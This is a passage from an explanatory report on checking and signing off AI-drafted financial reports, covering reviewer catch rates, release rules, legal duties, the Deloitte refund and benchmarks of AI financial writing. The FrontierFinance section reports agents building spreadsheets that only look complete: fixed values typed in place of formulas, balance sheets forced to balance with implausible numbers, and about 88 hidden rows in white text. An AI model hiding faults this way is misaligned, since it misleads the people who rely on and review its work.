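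Confidence marks seem to help people who know how to respond to them, as the senior accountants did. But they could also make reviewers neglect everything unmarked, including errors the checker missed. Explanations can also increase over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. This is another reason for a flag to show the two conflicting figures side by side.

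Seeded errors, which a company plants in drafts, are more promising for measuring reviewers' performance than for keeping them alert. Beck and colleagues gave some workers three wrong figures at the start and others three right ones, and both groups judged the next seven about equally well. Reviewers might react differently if someone told them afterwards what they had missed.

To measure what share of errors a reviewer catches, a company could plant 20 errors in a batch of drafts. If the reviewer finds 15 of them, the catch rate is 75%. If the same reviewer also finds six real errors, the batch probably contained about eight (6 / 0.75), so about two remain. The estimate is rough, because with only 20 planted errors the true catch rate could be from 51% to 91%. It also depends on the planted errors being as hard to find as real ones. Someone has to remove every planted error before release.

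A second reader should help most with errors that a careful person usually notices. If two readers each catch 77% of such errors and their misses are unrelated, together they would miss about 5%. For harder errors, of which each reader catches only 31%, they would still miss about 48%. As with two AI checkers, the readers will probably miss some of the same errors, and the second may read less carefully knowing that someone has already checked the draft.

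It makes sense for two readers to check a draft separately and then compare their lists of errors. The overlap also lets them estimate how many errors remain. If one reader finds eight errors and the other finds six, with four on both lists, they have found ten between them. The draft probably contained about 12 (8 × 6 / 4), which leaves about two. The true total is likely to be somewhat higher, because an error that one reader misses is often hard for the other to catch as well.

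The choice of reviewer may matter more than how the company rewards them. Among the crowd workers who answered a survey about their attitudes to AI, sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts but also rejected more correct figures. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers had no clear effect, but such a small bonus is a weak test of whether rewards help.

The crowd workers rejected fewer figures when the review form required them to type in the right value for each one they rejected. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy barely changed, at 68% compared with 66%. A missed error in a financial report usually does more harm than a false alarm, so it seems better to let reviewers flag a figure first and leave the correction for later.

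Reviewers can also read the sources before opening the draft. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on an AI's recommendation if they have to make their own decision before seeing it. The research it summarises concerns AI-assisted decisions in general, but a reviewer could apply it by first noting whether revenue, profit and margin rose or fell, what reasons management gives, and anything unusual about the period. For Home Depot, those notes would include the 14-week quarter, so the reviewer would easily see that the memo omits it.

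## Deciding on release and signing off

After the checks, someone has to decide whether the report can go out. Suppose software catches 90% of the wrong claims in a 50-claim draft and a reviewer catches half of the rest. About 3.2% of reports would still contain an error. A company can't remove that risk entirely, but it can decide in advance which findings block a report's release and who is responsible for releasing it.

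### A release rule

The rule below is a suggestion for reports that go outside the company. A critical claim is one where an error would reverse a conclusion or hide something like a loss or a missed forecast.

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| A claim contradicts the source bundle | Block until someone corrects it and the software has checked the new wording |
| A critical claim has no evidence, or the software abstains on it | Block until a person finds evidence or removes the claim |
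| A required fact is missing | Block until the draft includes it |
| The sources changed after the checks | Block and repeat the checks |
| A cause, comparison or hedge lacks clear support | A reviewer decides |
| The software abstains on a less important figure | A reviewer decides |
| Two sources conflict | A reviewer decides which one applies and records why |
| A figure matches a fact for the same company, period, measure and unit | Pass, with occasional spot checks |

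In the invented wholesaler's first draft, "Operating profit rose 3.5%" and "Operating margin fell 1.5%" would both block the report. The freight explanation would go to a reviewer, and the two revenue figures would pass. The first row also blocks trivial errors, such as growth stated as 8.6% instead of 8.5%.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proves that an overall score can hide a critical weakness, which is a risk for a company that releases every draft scoring above a threshold. Suppose one system handles nine kinds of field perfectly but gets every plus and minus sign wrong, while another scores 85% on all ten. With equal weights, the first system averages 90% and ranks higher, although it would report every loss as a profit. The paper therefore sets a separate limit, or gate, for each kind of critical error, covering amounts, identifiers,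 signs, units, periods, positions in a table and links to evidence. If a system fails any gate, its output can't be accepted automatically, however high its average.

The paper is about software that reads scanned documents, and it offers theory without test results, but most of its rules also apply to drafted reports. One rule is that technical failures should stop a document. If the checker times out or doesn't recognise a currency, the item goes to a person. This is easy to overlook because a crashed checker raises no flags, so the draft looks clean.

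### Combining software and a reviewer

This table assumes 1,000 drafts with 50 claims each, and that 1.3% of the claims are wrong, roughly the rate in the memo study. All the detection rates are also assumptions.

| Checks | Claims still wrong | Faulty reports per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 480 |
| Software catches 90% | 0.13% | 63 |
| Software, then a reviewer who catches a fifth of the rest | 0.104% | 51 |
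| Software, then a reviewer who catches half of the rest | 0.065% | 32 |
| Software, then a reviewer who catches 85% of the rest | 0.0195% | 10 |

The last column uses the same formula as before. The share of faulty reports is 1 − (1 − 0.00065)^50, or 3.2%, if half of the remaining errors are caught, and 5.1% if a fifth are caught.

The 90% is close to what FinGround achieved in its main test. Nobody seems to have measured the other rate, the share of a checker's missed errors that a reviewer then finds. A fifth may be more realistic than a half, because the software will already have removed the most obvious errors. The remaining errors will include confusions between similar measures, and the crowd workers caught only 31% of the figures that broke a definition. At that rate, 4.4% of reports would still contain an error.

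The example also assumes that errors are independent and that every correction is right. Real errors cluster, so the formula somewhat overstates the number of faulty reports. Bad corrections would raise the actual number.

To get down to one faulty report in 100, the reviewer would have to catch about 85% of what the software missed. Alternatively, the reviewer could keep catching half, and the software could improve its catch rate from 90% to 97%. Improving the software looks easier for figures, since it can compare them exactly with the tables, but much less promising for explanations.

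An error rate of 3.2% would be within the 10% limit suggested earlier for minor errors. But if more than about 3% of the remaining errors were critical, the company would exceed the suggested limit of one report in 1,000. This is the main reason to have a person check every critical claim, including those the software passed. Checking five critical claims in a report takes about four minutes at the crowd workers' pace, once the right tables are open.

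### When lighter review is reasonable

Accepting some output automatically and sending the rest to people is called selective automation. The decision depends on how likely an item is to be wrong, what an error would cost and how good the reviewer is. Let q be the probability that a claim is right, L the cost of releasing an error, c the cost of a check, and r the probability that the claim is still wrong after the check. Releasing the claim unchecked costs (1 − q) × L on average, and checking it costs c + r × L. Checking is therefore cheaper when

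q < 1 − r − c/L

In the earlier example of a fairly good checker, 15% of flagged claims were wrong, so q is 0.85. If the reviewer corrects four in five of those errors, r is 0.03. A one-minute check is then worth doing when an error would waste more than about eight minutes, so it makes sense to check nearly every flagged claim.

For a claim that the software passed, q is about 0.9987, and a reviewer who catches half of the errors brings r down to 0.00065. A one-minute check is then worthwhile only if an error would do more harm than losing about 1,500 minutes, or 26 hours, of work. A slightly wrong growth rate in an internal summary would do far less harm than that, but an earnings release that reports a fall in profit as a rise could easily do more.

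Under lighter review, a person would therefore check the flagged and critical claims, look for missing facts and read the whole draft for sense, but would not trace every other figure. A report could reasonably qualify if:

- it goes only to readers inside the company;
- it has the same measures and layout as earlier reports;
- software inserted the figures from a fact ledger;
- it gives only causes that someone has confirmed;
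- the company has tested this combination of model, prompt and checker.

Filings and earnings releases should get a full review. So should any report on an unusual period, like Home Depot's 14-week quarter, because the standard checks may not cover whatever is unusual about it.

At FinGround's false-alarm rate of 6.1%, only about 2% of 50-claim drafts would come through without a flag, so also requiring that the software raise no flags would disqualify almost every draft. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.5%, about 43% would come through without a flag. A company that wants to save reviewers' time may gain more from reducing false alarms than from catching a few more errors.

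Full automation requires a lot of testing. Showing with 95% confidence that one kind of critical error occurs in less than 0.1% of cases takes about 3,000 error-free cases. The scanned-documents paper warns that running several such tests weakens the overall guarantee, since each gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. If a company splits the 5% risk equally among seven gates, each gate needs about 4,940 error-free cases. With ten signed figures per report, testing the gate for signs alone would take almost 500 reports.

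*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* distinguishes four levels of use. At the first, the company only measures the system. At the second, a person verifies all critical fields before anyone uses the output. At the third, the company automatically accepts specified low-risk fields, and at the fourth, it automatically accepts everything within a defined scope. Most finance departments write too few reports to justify going beyond the second level for external documents, though the third might suit a repetitive internal summary.

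The company should set its limits before it sees the test results. If reviewers then can't keep up with the items sent to them, the company must not, according to the paper, relax the limits to reduce the workload. It would have to find more reviewers or produce fewer reports.

### Who signs, and what they record

A careful sign-off usually involves three people. The preparer assembles the source bundle, runs the model and answers for the draft as if they had written it. A reviewer who took no part in the drafting checks it against the sources. The approver has the authority to release the report and decides any questions the other two couldn't settle. In a small company the reviewer and the approver may be the same person, but the preparer shouldn't review their own draft.

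Anthropic assumes a similar arrangement in its documents for financial firms. Axios' *Anthropic deepens its ties to Wall Street* (2026) reported that the company released ten agent templates on May 5, 2026, for work such as building pitchbooks and reviewing valuations. The notes that accompany the software, Anthropic's *Claude for Financial Services* (2026), call for human sign-off and "review by a qualified professional". The agents don't post entries to a ledger or make investment recommendations, and the firm using them is responsible for verifying their output. Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* adds that users approve the work before it is sent to a client, filed or acted on.

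These documents leave each firm to decide what approval involves, including how many claims a reviewer should trace and whether the person who wrote the prompt may also approve the result. Anthropic's deployment guide, *Claude for the financial industry*, describes suitable work as work that follows a standard structure and that a senior person reviews before it ships. It advises firms not to start with novel or high-stakes tasks.

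The record should let someone reconstruct the decision a year later. An entry for the wholesaler's profit sentence might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sources | Management accounts, version 3, with a digital fingerprint of the file |
| Drafting | Model and version, prompt version, time of the draft |
| Original claim | "Operating profit rose 3.5%" |
| Evidence | Operating profit of $49.5 million, against $51.3 million last year |
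| Flag | Contradicted: wrong direction |
| Edit | Reviewer's name and the time; "rose" changed to "fell" |
| Second check | Passed |
| Release | Approver's name, the date and any questions still open |

The digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone later changes a figure in the accounts, the file's code will no longer match the one on record. The record also needs the versions of the prompt and the checking rules, because changing either can alter the error rate even when the model stays the same.

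Software can log much of this automatically. Anthropic's hosted agents keep an audit log where compliance staff can inspect every tool call. Such a log shows which files the agent opened but not whether the reviewer opened them, so the firm has to record human checks separately.

The scanned-documents paper recommends counting four outcomes of review: the reviewer corrects a real error, accepts an error, changes something that was right, or passes an unclear case to someone else. The count of accepted errors will be incomplete unless another person later rechecks a sample of the approved reports, but without that count the company knows only that a review took place.

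### What the law requires

In the United States, the strictest duties apply to the annual 10-K and the quarterly 10-Q, which the chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify under Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. They declare that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no material omission that would make it misleading. The certification covers the whole report, including any AI-drafted paragraph in the MD&A. Section 906 adds criminal penalties, including up to 20 years in prison, for an officer who wilfully certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the requirements.

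The same officers have to evaluate the company's disclosure controls. Under the SEC's Rule 13a-15, these are the procedures for recording the information the company must disclose, passing it to management and reporting it on time. The rule doesn't mention language models, but if a model drafts part of a filing, the checks on that draft seem to belong among these controls. Officers who know nothing about those checks would find it hard to call the controls effective.

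Unlike the 10-Q that follows it, an earnings release doesn't need the officers' certification, although the general rules against misleading investors still apply. A company therefore has reason to apply its own rule to the release at least as strictly as to the 10-Q.

Brokerage firms have further duties under the rules of FINRA, the industry body that oversees them. Rule 2210 generally requires a qualified supervisor to approve communications to retail investors before the firm uses them. The firm must record the approver's name, the date and the source of any statistical table or chart. Rule 2241 requires firms that publish equity research to have procedures to ensure that stated facts are based on reliable information. In Regulatory Notice 24-09, issued in June 2024, FINRA reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. A memo that circulates only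 inside an investment fund would usually fall outside Rules 2210 and 2241, even if the fund makes large share purchases based on it.

In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 requires the board to approve the annual accounts and the strategic report, which contains much of the narrative. A director who knows that a statement in the strategic report is untrue, or is reckless about whether it is true, can be liable to the company for the resulting loss. A court might find that a director who approved AI-drafted text without reading it was reckless.

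The European Union's AI Act hardly covers the drafting of financial reports, though some researchers cite it as a reason to check AI-written financial text. Its list of high-risk uses, as adopted in 2024, includes assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance, but not drafting a company's financial report. Article 50 requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, which might include an earnings release. However, the duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A genuine sign-off should normally meet both conditions.

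### What auditors are likely to ask

A company can't rely on its auditors to check the narrative. US audit standards require auditors to read the other parts of an annual report, including the MD&A, and consider whether these materially conflict with the audited statements, but don't require them to trace each sentence to its source.

Audit regulators have said little about AI-drafted reports. The *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024) from the PCAOB, which regulates US auditors, covers generative AI in both audits and financial reporting, but it gives only staff views and isn't a rule. Auditors were starting to use the same tools. Going Concern's *The PCAOB Asked Big Firms How They're Using Generative AI* reports that some firms told the regulator their staff could use generative AI for first drafts of audit-related memos and presentations.

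Two years later, according to the audit software company Fieldguide, the PCAOB had issued no standard or staff guidance specific to AI and was still researching the subject. By then, dozens of letters had asked the regulator to put AI and private equity's role in accounting at the top of its agenda, as Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reported in May. The PCAOB updated its agenda on October 1 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*). For now, it relies mainly on general standards, including a new one on audit firms' own quality control that is due to take effect on December 15, 2026. *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000* (Hagy, 2026) covers the regulator's answers to questions about the new standard.

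The most practical guidance for companies comes from advice for auditors, which the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, published in October 2026. According to *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026), auditors should establish near the start of an audit how much the company's accounts depend on AI, including indirectly through other parts of the business. The advice isn't law, but a finance department should expect auditors to ask about this, and it will be easier to answer with records of which passages a model drafted and who checked them.

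Britain's Financial Reporting Council published guidance for auditors on AI in audits in June 2025. It includes an example of how they might use an AI tool and advice on what to document, but it doesn't cover how companies should review a drafted report.

### Deloitte's refund

The best-known failure of review involves a report by the accounting firm Deloitte, though it wasn't a financial report. Deloitte's Australian arm received about A$440,000 to review a government computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the government published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

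In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee for a review it had done for a government department. In a corrected version of the review, the firm disclosed that it had used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, for part of the work. The department said the review's substance and recommendations hadn't changed.

These errors were fairly easy to find. A reviewer can look up a reference in a minute or search a judgment for a quotation, and the release rule above would have stopped any quotation without a source in the bundle. Probably nobody checked the references because they looked ordinary. A lack of expertise is an unlikely explanation at a firm like Deloitte.

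A comparable public case in financial reporting is hard to find. Workiva's survey suggests that AI errors reach outsiders, but its results don't name any companies. A company that corrects a sentence in its next report has little reason to add that a model wrote the first version, so the scarcity of public cases is weak evidence that such errors are rare.

### Accountability or formality

Sign-off matters mainly because it makes a person responsible for the report. Unlike a model, the person who approves a draft can be fired, fined or questioned by a regulator, so they have a reason to insist on proper checks. Sign-off also gives readers someone to hold to account, as the Australian government did with Deloitte. Accountants seem to share this view. *False info, real problems* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that they tend to treat made-up AI output as a problem of governance first and technology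 second, and see human review as an essential part of the solution.

Critics reply that a signature shows who is responsible for a report but not whether anyone checked it. Farrell (2026), in *Your firm's review process runs on a signal AI doesn't send*, argues that AI output looks excellent throughout, which makes it much harder to find the parts that need scrutiny.

Faster drafting increases the pressure to cut checking short. Anthropic's deployment guide reports that agents from the rating company Moody's cut the time to prepare a credit memo from 40 hours to two minutes. If tracing 50 claims takes 40 minutes, checking such a memo takes 20 times as long as preparing it, and a manager under pressure will see checking as the place to save more time. The guide also suggests judging a pilot partly by how often users keep the model's draft "without a meaningful rewrite". Rewarding teams for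 a high score on this measure may encourage them to read less closely.

Suppliers are also looking beyond human approval of each output. Ni (2026), in *Stop prompting, start delegating*, reports that Anthropic's head of banking told a conference in June that the future was agents operating autonomously alongside employees. This can be compatible with the promise of human sign-off, since an agent can work alone overnight and leave its drafts for approval in the morning. But at the same pace, a reviewer would need 20 hours to trace every claim in 30 memos left overnight.

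Both sides have a point. Sign-off makes someone responsible for a report even if that person checks nothing, but it reduces errors only to the extent that the reviewer finds them. In the worked example, replacing a reviewer who catches half of the remaining errors with one who signs every report without finding any would raise the number of faulty reports from 32 to 63 per 1,000.

A company therefore shouldn't count sign-off as an error check until it has measured what its reviewers catch, for instance by planting errors in drafts. It can also make it harder for reviewers to approve a report without checking it. The approval form could show each critical claim beside its source and ask for a decision on it, and the company could limit how many reports one person approves in a day. If a reviewer has passed 50 drafts in a row without a change, a second person could recheck a few of them to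 see whether the drafts were good or the reviewer missed errors.

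## How close finished drafts come to being usable with little revision

A report whose every sentence agrees with its sources can still need hours of work before release. It may lack parts that readers expect, such as a section on risks, or repeat the figures without drawing conclusions from them. Several research groups tested longer AI-written financial work in 2026, and the results depended heavily on the kind of document, and also on who or what scored the work.

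### Professional form

In the pilot for *FinReportBench*, three experts, each with more than ten years' experience, read 75 reports that three models had written for 25 requests. They rated each report's readiness from 1 to 5, and all 75 got a 1, the lowest score. The ratings therefore don't show whether some reports were closer to usable than others. Most of the problems concerned sourcing, presentation and missing professional components.

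Tang and colleagues then used the experts' preferences to write 35 criteria in three layers:

- Deliverability (4 criteria): the report is visible, readable and not broken.
- Report identity (4 criteria): it looks like institutional research, as opposed to a web page, a slide deck or a direct answer to a question.
- Institutional completeness (27 criteria): it has a proper front page, a named publisher, compliance text, a page system and well-sourced charts, and no leftover traces of how a model produced it.

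A report that fails the first layer scores zero. Otherwise, its third-layer score is multiplied by its second-layer score, so a report that earns 40% for identity keeps only 40% of its points for completeness.

Nine models each wrote reports for 244 requests, half in Chinese and half in English. They started from a research file with the evidence already collected, because the experts had said analysts would use a model this way. Nearly every report passed the first layer. MiniMax M2.7 had the highest total, 22.6 out of 100, and Qwen 3.6 27B the lowest, 15.1. The other seven (two more MiniMax models, two DeepSeek models, GLM-5.2, Qwen 3.7 Max and Kimi K2.6) scored between 17.7 and 21.8.

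The scaling makes the drafts look worse than they were. MiniMax M2.7 earned 40.0% for identity and 46.6% for completeness, so it met nearly half of what the criteria required. On five criteria, every model's score rounds to zero. Some of the missing parts, such as the analysts' names and qualifications, are also details a model can't know or shouldn't invent. A company could put those in a reusable template.

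Written drafting rules helped a lot. Software produced the rules by finding failures that recurred across models and turning them into short instructions for planning, writing and reviewing a report. Tang and colleagues compared 100 pairs of drafts from five of the models, with one draft in each pair written with the rules and one without. The rules raised the average score for identity by 33.85 points and for completeness by 13.83. Without the rules, no model had scored above 40.0 for identity or 46.6 for completeness, so the averages with them were probably no higher than about 74 and 60.

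These gains are slightly circular, because the rules came from failures on the same criteria used to measure the improvement. Tang and colleagues don't report showing the improved drafts to the experts, who might still have given them a 1. A language model scored the drafts instead. It agreed with the experts on all 71 comparisons in a validation test, but that test had only 18 reports, three of which were real published ones that should have been easy to pick out.

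The benchmark also has two gaps that matter to a finance department. None of the nine drafting models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The criteria cover how a finished report looks and what it contains, so a well-presented report with a wrong profit figure could score highly.

### Accurate drafts with little analysis

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AnalysisBank*, measured how much a draft adds to its sources. They counted a claim as an insight if it went beyond what a careful reader would get from the source data. In one example, an analyst reported that a bank's investment banking fees had fallen 47% in a year, but added that investors had feared worse and that the same business at Citi had shrunk by 64%, so the bank may have gained market share. A draft that gave only the 47% would pass every grounding check but leave out what an investor most needs.

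When simply asked to write reports from earnings calls, GPT-5.1 had a factual precision of 99.3%, but only 15.7% of its claims were insights. In reports on daily market data, 9.8% were insights. At that rate, a report with 50 claims would contain about five insights, and an analyst would have to add any others that were needed.

Yang and colleagues tried to raise the share of insights with a library of analytical moves from 550 expert reports of each kind. An entry might pair a situation, such as a smaller fall than a competitor's, with the comparison an expert would make. The library raised GPT-5.1's share to 22.3% for market data but only to 16.9% for earnings calls. Smaller models gained more but sometimes became less accurate. Qwen3-8B's share rose from 6.6% to 18.0% on earnings calls, while its factual precision fell from 94.9% to 89.8%.

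How many insights a draft needs depends on the document. A monthly summary for a department head may need only one or two, and a reader who knows the business can supply others, but an investment memo without any is hardly worth sending.

### Financial models

Analysts often base a memo on a financial model, a spreadsheet that projects a company's results and estimates what the company or a deal is worth. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could build these models from scratch. The tasks included valuing the retailer AutoZone and planning a debt-funded purchase of the games company Electronic Arts. People with two to five years' experience in finance did ten of the 25 tasks, and human graders compared their work with that of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

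| | Human experts | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 77.2% | 70.9% | 61.8% |
| Lowest score | 67.6% | 49.2% | 35.3% |
| Highest score | 88.6% | 80.6% | 76.1% |
| Average time | 18.3 hours | 0.97 hours | 0.71 hours |
| Spreadsheets easier to rebuild than to fix | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-5.4 outscored the human on three of the ten tasks, and its average score was only six points lower. But its worst work was much worse than the human's, so someone has to read each spreadsheet to find out whether it is good or bad.

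Krumdick and colleagues didn't measure how long the salvageable spreadsheets would take to fix, but their figures allow a rough estimate of when fixing them would save time. Suppose a person spends 2.5 hours assessing each GPT-5.4 spreadsheet, roughly what grading took, and rebuilds two in ten from scratch at 18.3 hours each. Assessing and rebuilding would take an average of 2.5 + 0.2 × 18.3 = 6.2 hours per task, so GPT-5.4 would save time as long as each of the other eight took less than about 15 hours to fix. With six restarts in ten, Opus 4.6 would save time if the other four took less than about 12 hours each. So even a draft that needs heavy revision can save time, provided the reviewer finds what is wrong with it.

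Some of the faults were hard to find. The agents often typed fixed values where formulas belonged, so a spreadsheet looked complete but wouldn't update when someone changed an assumption. Some balance sheets balanced only because an agent had inserted an implausible number. One agent avoided a standard spreadsheet function by building about 88 hidden rows in white text. The human experts' spreadsheets worked properly, and their weaknesses were mostly in judgement, such as assuming the same growth rate every year without saying why.

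The comparison between people and agents isn't quite even. A finance expert graded the human work, while trained annotators supervised by an analyst graded the agents' work. The people also couldn't use their usual plug-ins, which probably slowed them down. With only ten tasks, the difference between one restart and two could be chance.

The study also shows that an AI judge can grade more generously than humans. Using the same detailed criteria, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% and Opus 4.6 an average of 83.0% across all 25 tasks. Those scores are 17 and 21 points higher than the human graders' averages, which cover only ten of the tasks.

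### Research questions and newer models

GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 are already some way behind the best models. Three benchmarks from the second half of 2026 include newer models, but all three rely on AI judges, and two score answers to research questions, which are not always full reports.

The first is also called *FrontierFinance* but is unrelated to the spreadsheet tasks. Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) wrote 220 questions of the kind investors ask, each with an average of 52 criteria for grading the answer. Most criteria are facts that a good answer should contain, so the score mainly measures omissions. Claude Fable 5 met 49.2% of the criteria. The researchers work for Samaya AI, whose own system came first with 56.0%.

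Results were much better for narrow questions. Samaya's system met 80% of the essential criteria on the easiest third of the questions, 63% on the middle third and 37% on the hardest. An easy question might ask what earnings guidance an airline gave on its latest call. A hard one might involve screening all large biotech companies for upcoming trial results, ranking them by how much analysts disagree, and analysing the top one.

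Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *FinAutoRubric*, tested even newer models on 100 questions from working analysts. GPT-6 Astra scored 77.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 71.6%. Companies usually want to leave judgement to people, but GPT-6 Astra did better on criteria about judgement (86.5%) than on facts (68.6%) or figures (70.3%). The judgement criteria accept any well-supported conclusion, whereas a figure has to match the expected value.

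The scores of 49% and 77% don't show that models improved in a few months, because the questions and criteria differ. Lee and colleagues scored the same answers to questions from three benchmarks twice, once with the experts' criteria and once with criteria generated by their own system. The two scores for an answer differed by an average of 19 to 22 percentage points. Lee and colleagues also argue that Samaya's criteria include many facts that the question never asked for. If so, a score of 49% overstates how much a reviewer would need to add.

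The third benchmark, FinanceGym, tests AI agents on writing long research reports. Xiao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FinanceHarness*, gave each of its 400 questions a cutoff date and let the agents read only articles published before it. An AI judge gives each report 0 to 4 points on each criterion, and the score is the share of points earned. Some criteria cover facts available by the cutoff, and others cover later events, which the agents could only predict.

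One open-weight model scored 25.3% with a basic set-up and 32.4% with specialised financial tools and workflows. Even Claude Opus 5 scored below 45% with those tools. These scores are a poor measure of how much editing the reports would need. If three criteria tested coverage of available facts and three tested foresight, a report that covered every fact perfectly but foresaw nothing would score 50%, and no reviewer could have improved it much before release. Scores for professional analysts on the same questions would make the results easier to interpret.

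### Reports written from price data

Describing how a share price or an index moved should be one of the easiest tasks for a model, because the only source is a single series of numbers. In *Systematic Multi-Aspect Evaluation of Time Series-Based Report Generation*, Fons, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) tested models from four families on four stock indices and two artificial price series. They conclude that the models can write high-quality reports and that larger models do better, but that even the larger ones can make errors of temporal logic and need human oversight.

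*AI Analyst* (Fons, Kochkina and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, gives an example of such an error. A report described a peak in mid-December 2023 followed by a decline in late September and early October 2023. Each movement may well be in the data, so a checker that verified them one at a time could pass both. A rule that compares the dates in a sequence would catch the error easily.

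In one paper, human reviewers gave GPT-4o's short reports on the S&P 500 5.0 out of 5 for fluency but 3.83 for consistency with the data. Some reports in the paper mentioned months that weren't in the data, or a 200-day moving average that nobody had supplied. Reviewers also noticed that the reports seemed to dwell on rises and avoid low points. The models tested are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the gap between fluency and accuracy is still instructive.

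To speed up revision, the researchers had a model colour each passage by whether it came from the data, an interpretation of the data, or outside knowledge. Overall, 80% of the labels were correct. Passages based on outside knowledge, such as a claim that government stimulus lifted the market, most need checking, but the model found only 17 of the 37 that an expert had identified, so an editor who relied on the labels to find them would miss more than half.

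### What AI did to analysts' reports and forecasts

Evidence from actual use comes from stock analysts. In December 2023, the data company FactSet added Mercury to its platform at no extra charge. Mercury is an AI tool that answers questions from FactSet's data and makes charts and presentations. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026) treated the launch as a natural experiment, an outside event that affects some people more than others. They measured how reports citing FactSet changed after the launch and subtracted the change in reports that didn't cite it. Their data cover 46,853 report-company pairs from January 2022 to October 2024.

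| Measure | Change in reports citing FactSet, relative to others |
|---|---|
| Distinct information sources | 26% more |
| Topics covered | 24% more |
| Analytical methods | 21% more |
| Publication within three days of a company's results | More common |
| Accuracy of earnings forecasts | 0.157 standard deviations lower |
| Extra share trading around publication | Lower, by 21% of the average |

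The fall in accuracy is modest, about 1.6 cents a share for a company whose analysts' forecast errors have a standard deviation of 10 cents a share.

A report with more information can come with a worse forecast because the analyst still has to reduce everything in it to one number. Suppose an analyst used to rely on a retailer's sales guidance and profit margin. An AI tool adds credit card data, a competitor's warning, freight prices and three industry surveys, some of which conflict. Each item may be correct and relevant, but the analyst has to check it, decide how much weight to give it and reconcile it with the others. An analyst without time for that may give too much weight to the most striking items.

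The data fit this explanation. After the launch, reports citing FactSet contained more conflicting signals about earnings, and reports with more conflicting signals had less accurate forecasts. Accuracy fell mainly among analysts who covered many companies, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day. For other analysts, the decline was mostly too small to detect.

Xue and colleagues also gave the signals from the reports, along with company data and other analysts' forecasts, to a random forest, a statistical model that averages many decision trees. Its forecasts didn't become less accurate after the launch, which suggests that the information was still good but people had trouble using it. This test isn't conclusive, because the model was trained partly on data that an analyst wouldn't have had yet.

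The study's main weakness is that the researchers couldn't see who used Mercury, only which reports cited FactSet. The share of reports citing FactSet rose from about a quarter to nearly half, so the makeup of that group changed. Some of the other analysts were presumably using ChatGPT. The researchers compared reports by the same analysts and found no similar effect for rival data platforms, which makes coincidence less likely. They also cite research in which general chatbots improved analysts' forecasts, perhaps because those tools saved time on routine work without adding material to read.

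Companies that draft reports with AI have reason to be careful about length, because a model can add another ten facts to a memo in seconds, and the reviewer has to check them all.

### Measured results and executives' statements

Descriptions of how particular companies use AI often mix measurements with impressions. The measured results, such as the Associated Press's story counts and the faster monthly accounts in Choi and Xie's study, mostly concern speed and volume, which companies record anyway. Statements about quality, such as those from an Associated Press editor and ON Semiconductor's finance chief, come from people with a reason to be positive. FactSet's managers, for instance, told investors that clients were making "meaningful usage" of its AI products and that this was helping to retain them. That is evidence of demand, and clients may well find the tools useful, but it doesn't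 show that the clients' reports need fewer corrections.

Claims about time saved are also incomplete if they count only the time until the model finishes, as the two-minute figure for Moody's credit memos does. A fair figure would cover the time from the request to the approved report, including time spent on discarded drafts.

### Which reports are nearest to light revision

Routine internal summaries probably come closest to being usable with little revision. They have the same measures and layout every month, software can insert the figures, and readers don't expect much analysis. The editor's main job is to notice anything unusual and confirm the reasons for it. Short earnings stories and descriptions of market movements are similar, as long as they report what happened without trying to explain it.

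A client summary of one company's results needs somewhat more work, because clients want explanations and the language model may not have evidence for them. Investment memos need more revision, since many drafts contain a contradicted claim and even an accurate draft may contain little of substance. Research on whole industries seems to need more still, since no system met more than 39% of the criteria for questions about sectors and the wider economy on Samaya's benchmark. Using a language model to draft a financial model can save a lot of time, but the draft often needs substantial repairs.

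Reports published under an institution's name are harder to judge. They did badly in Tang and colleagues' pilot, but a good template and a page of drafting rules might fix many of the faults that the experts noticed first. A passage in a company filing may need few changes and still require a full review, because the editor can't know in advance how much will need changing.

This ranking relies on test scores and some guesswork. A direct measure would be edit distance, the smallest number of words someone has to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's draft into the released report. None of the results above includes it, although it is easy to collect because a company only has to keep both versions.

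Edit distance should be reported with the number of claims changed, because a one-word correction can matter more than a long rewrite. An editor who dislikes the model's style might replace 300 words without changing any claims. A low edit distance is also a good sign only if the released reports are accurate.

To find that out, someone who wasn't involved would have to recheck a random sample of released reports against their sources, and do the same for reports that people drafted. Rechecking 50 reports with 50 claims each would take about 33 hours at 48 seconds a claim, the pace of the crowd workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment. If the checker missed nothing and found no errors, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of its reports contained one.
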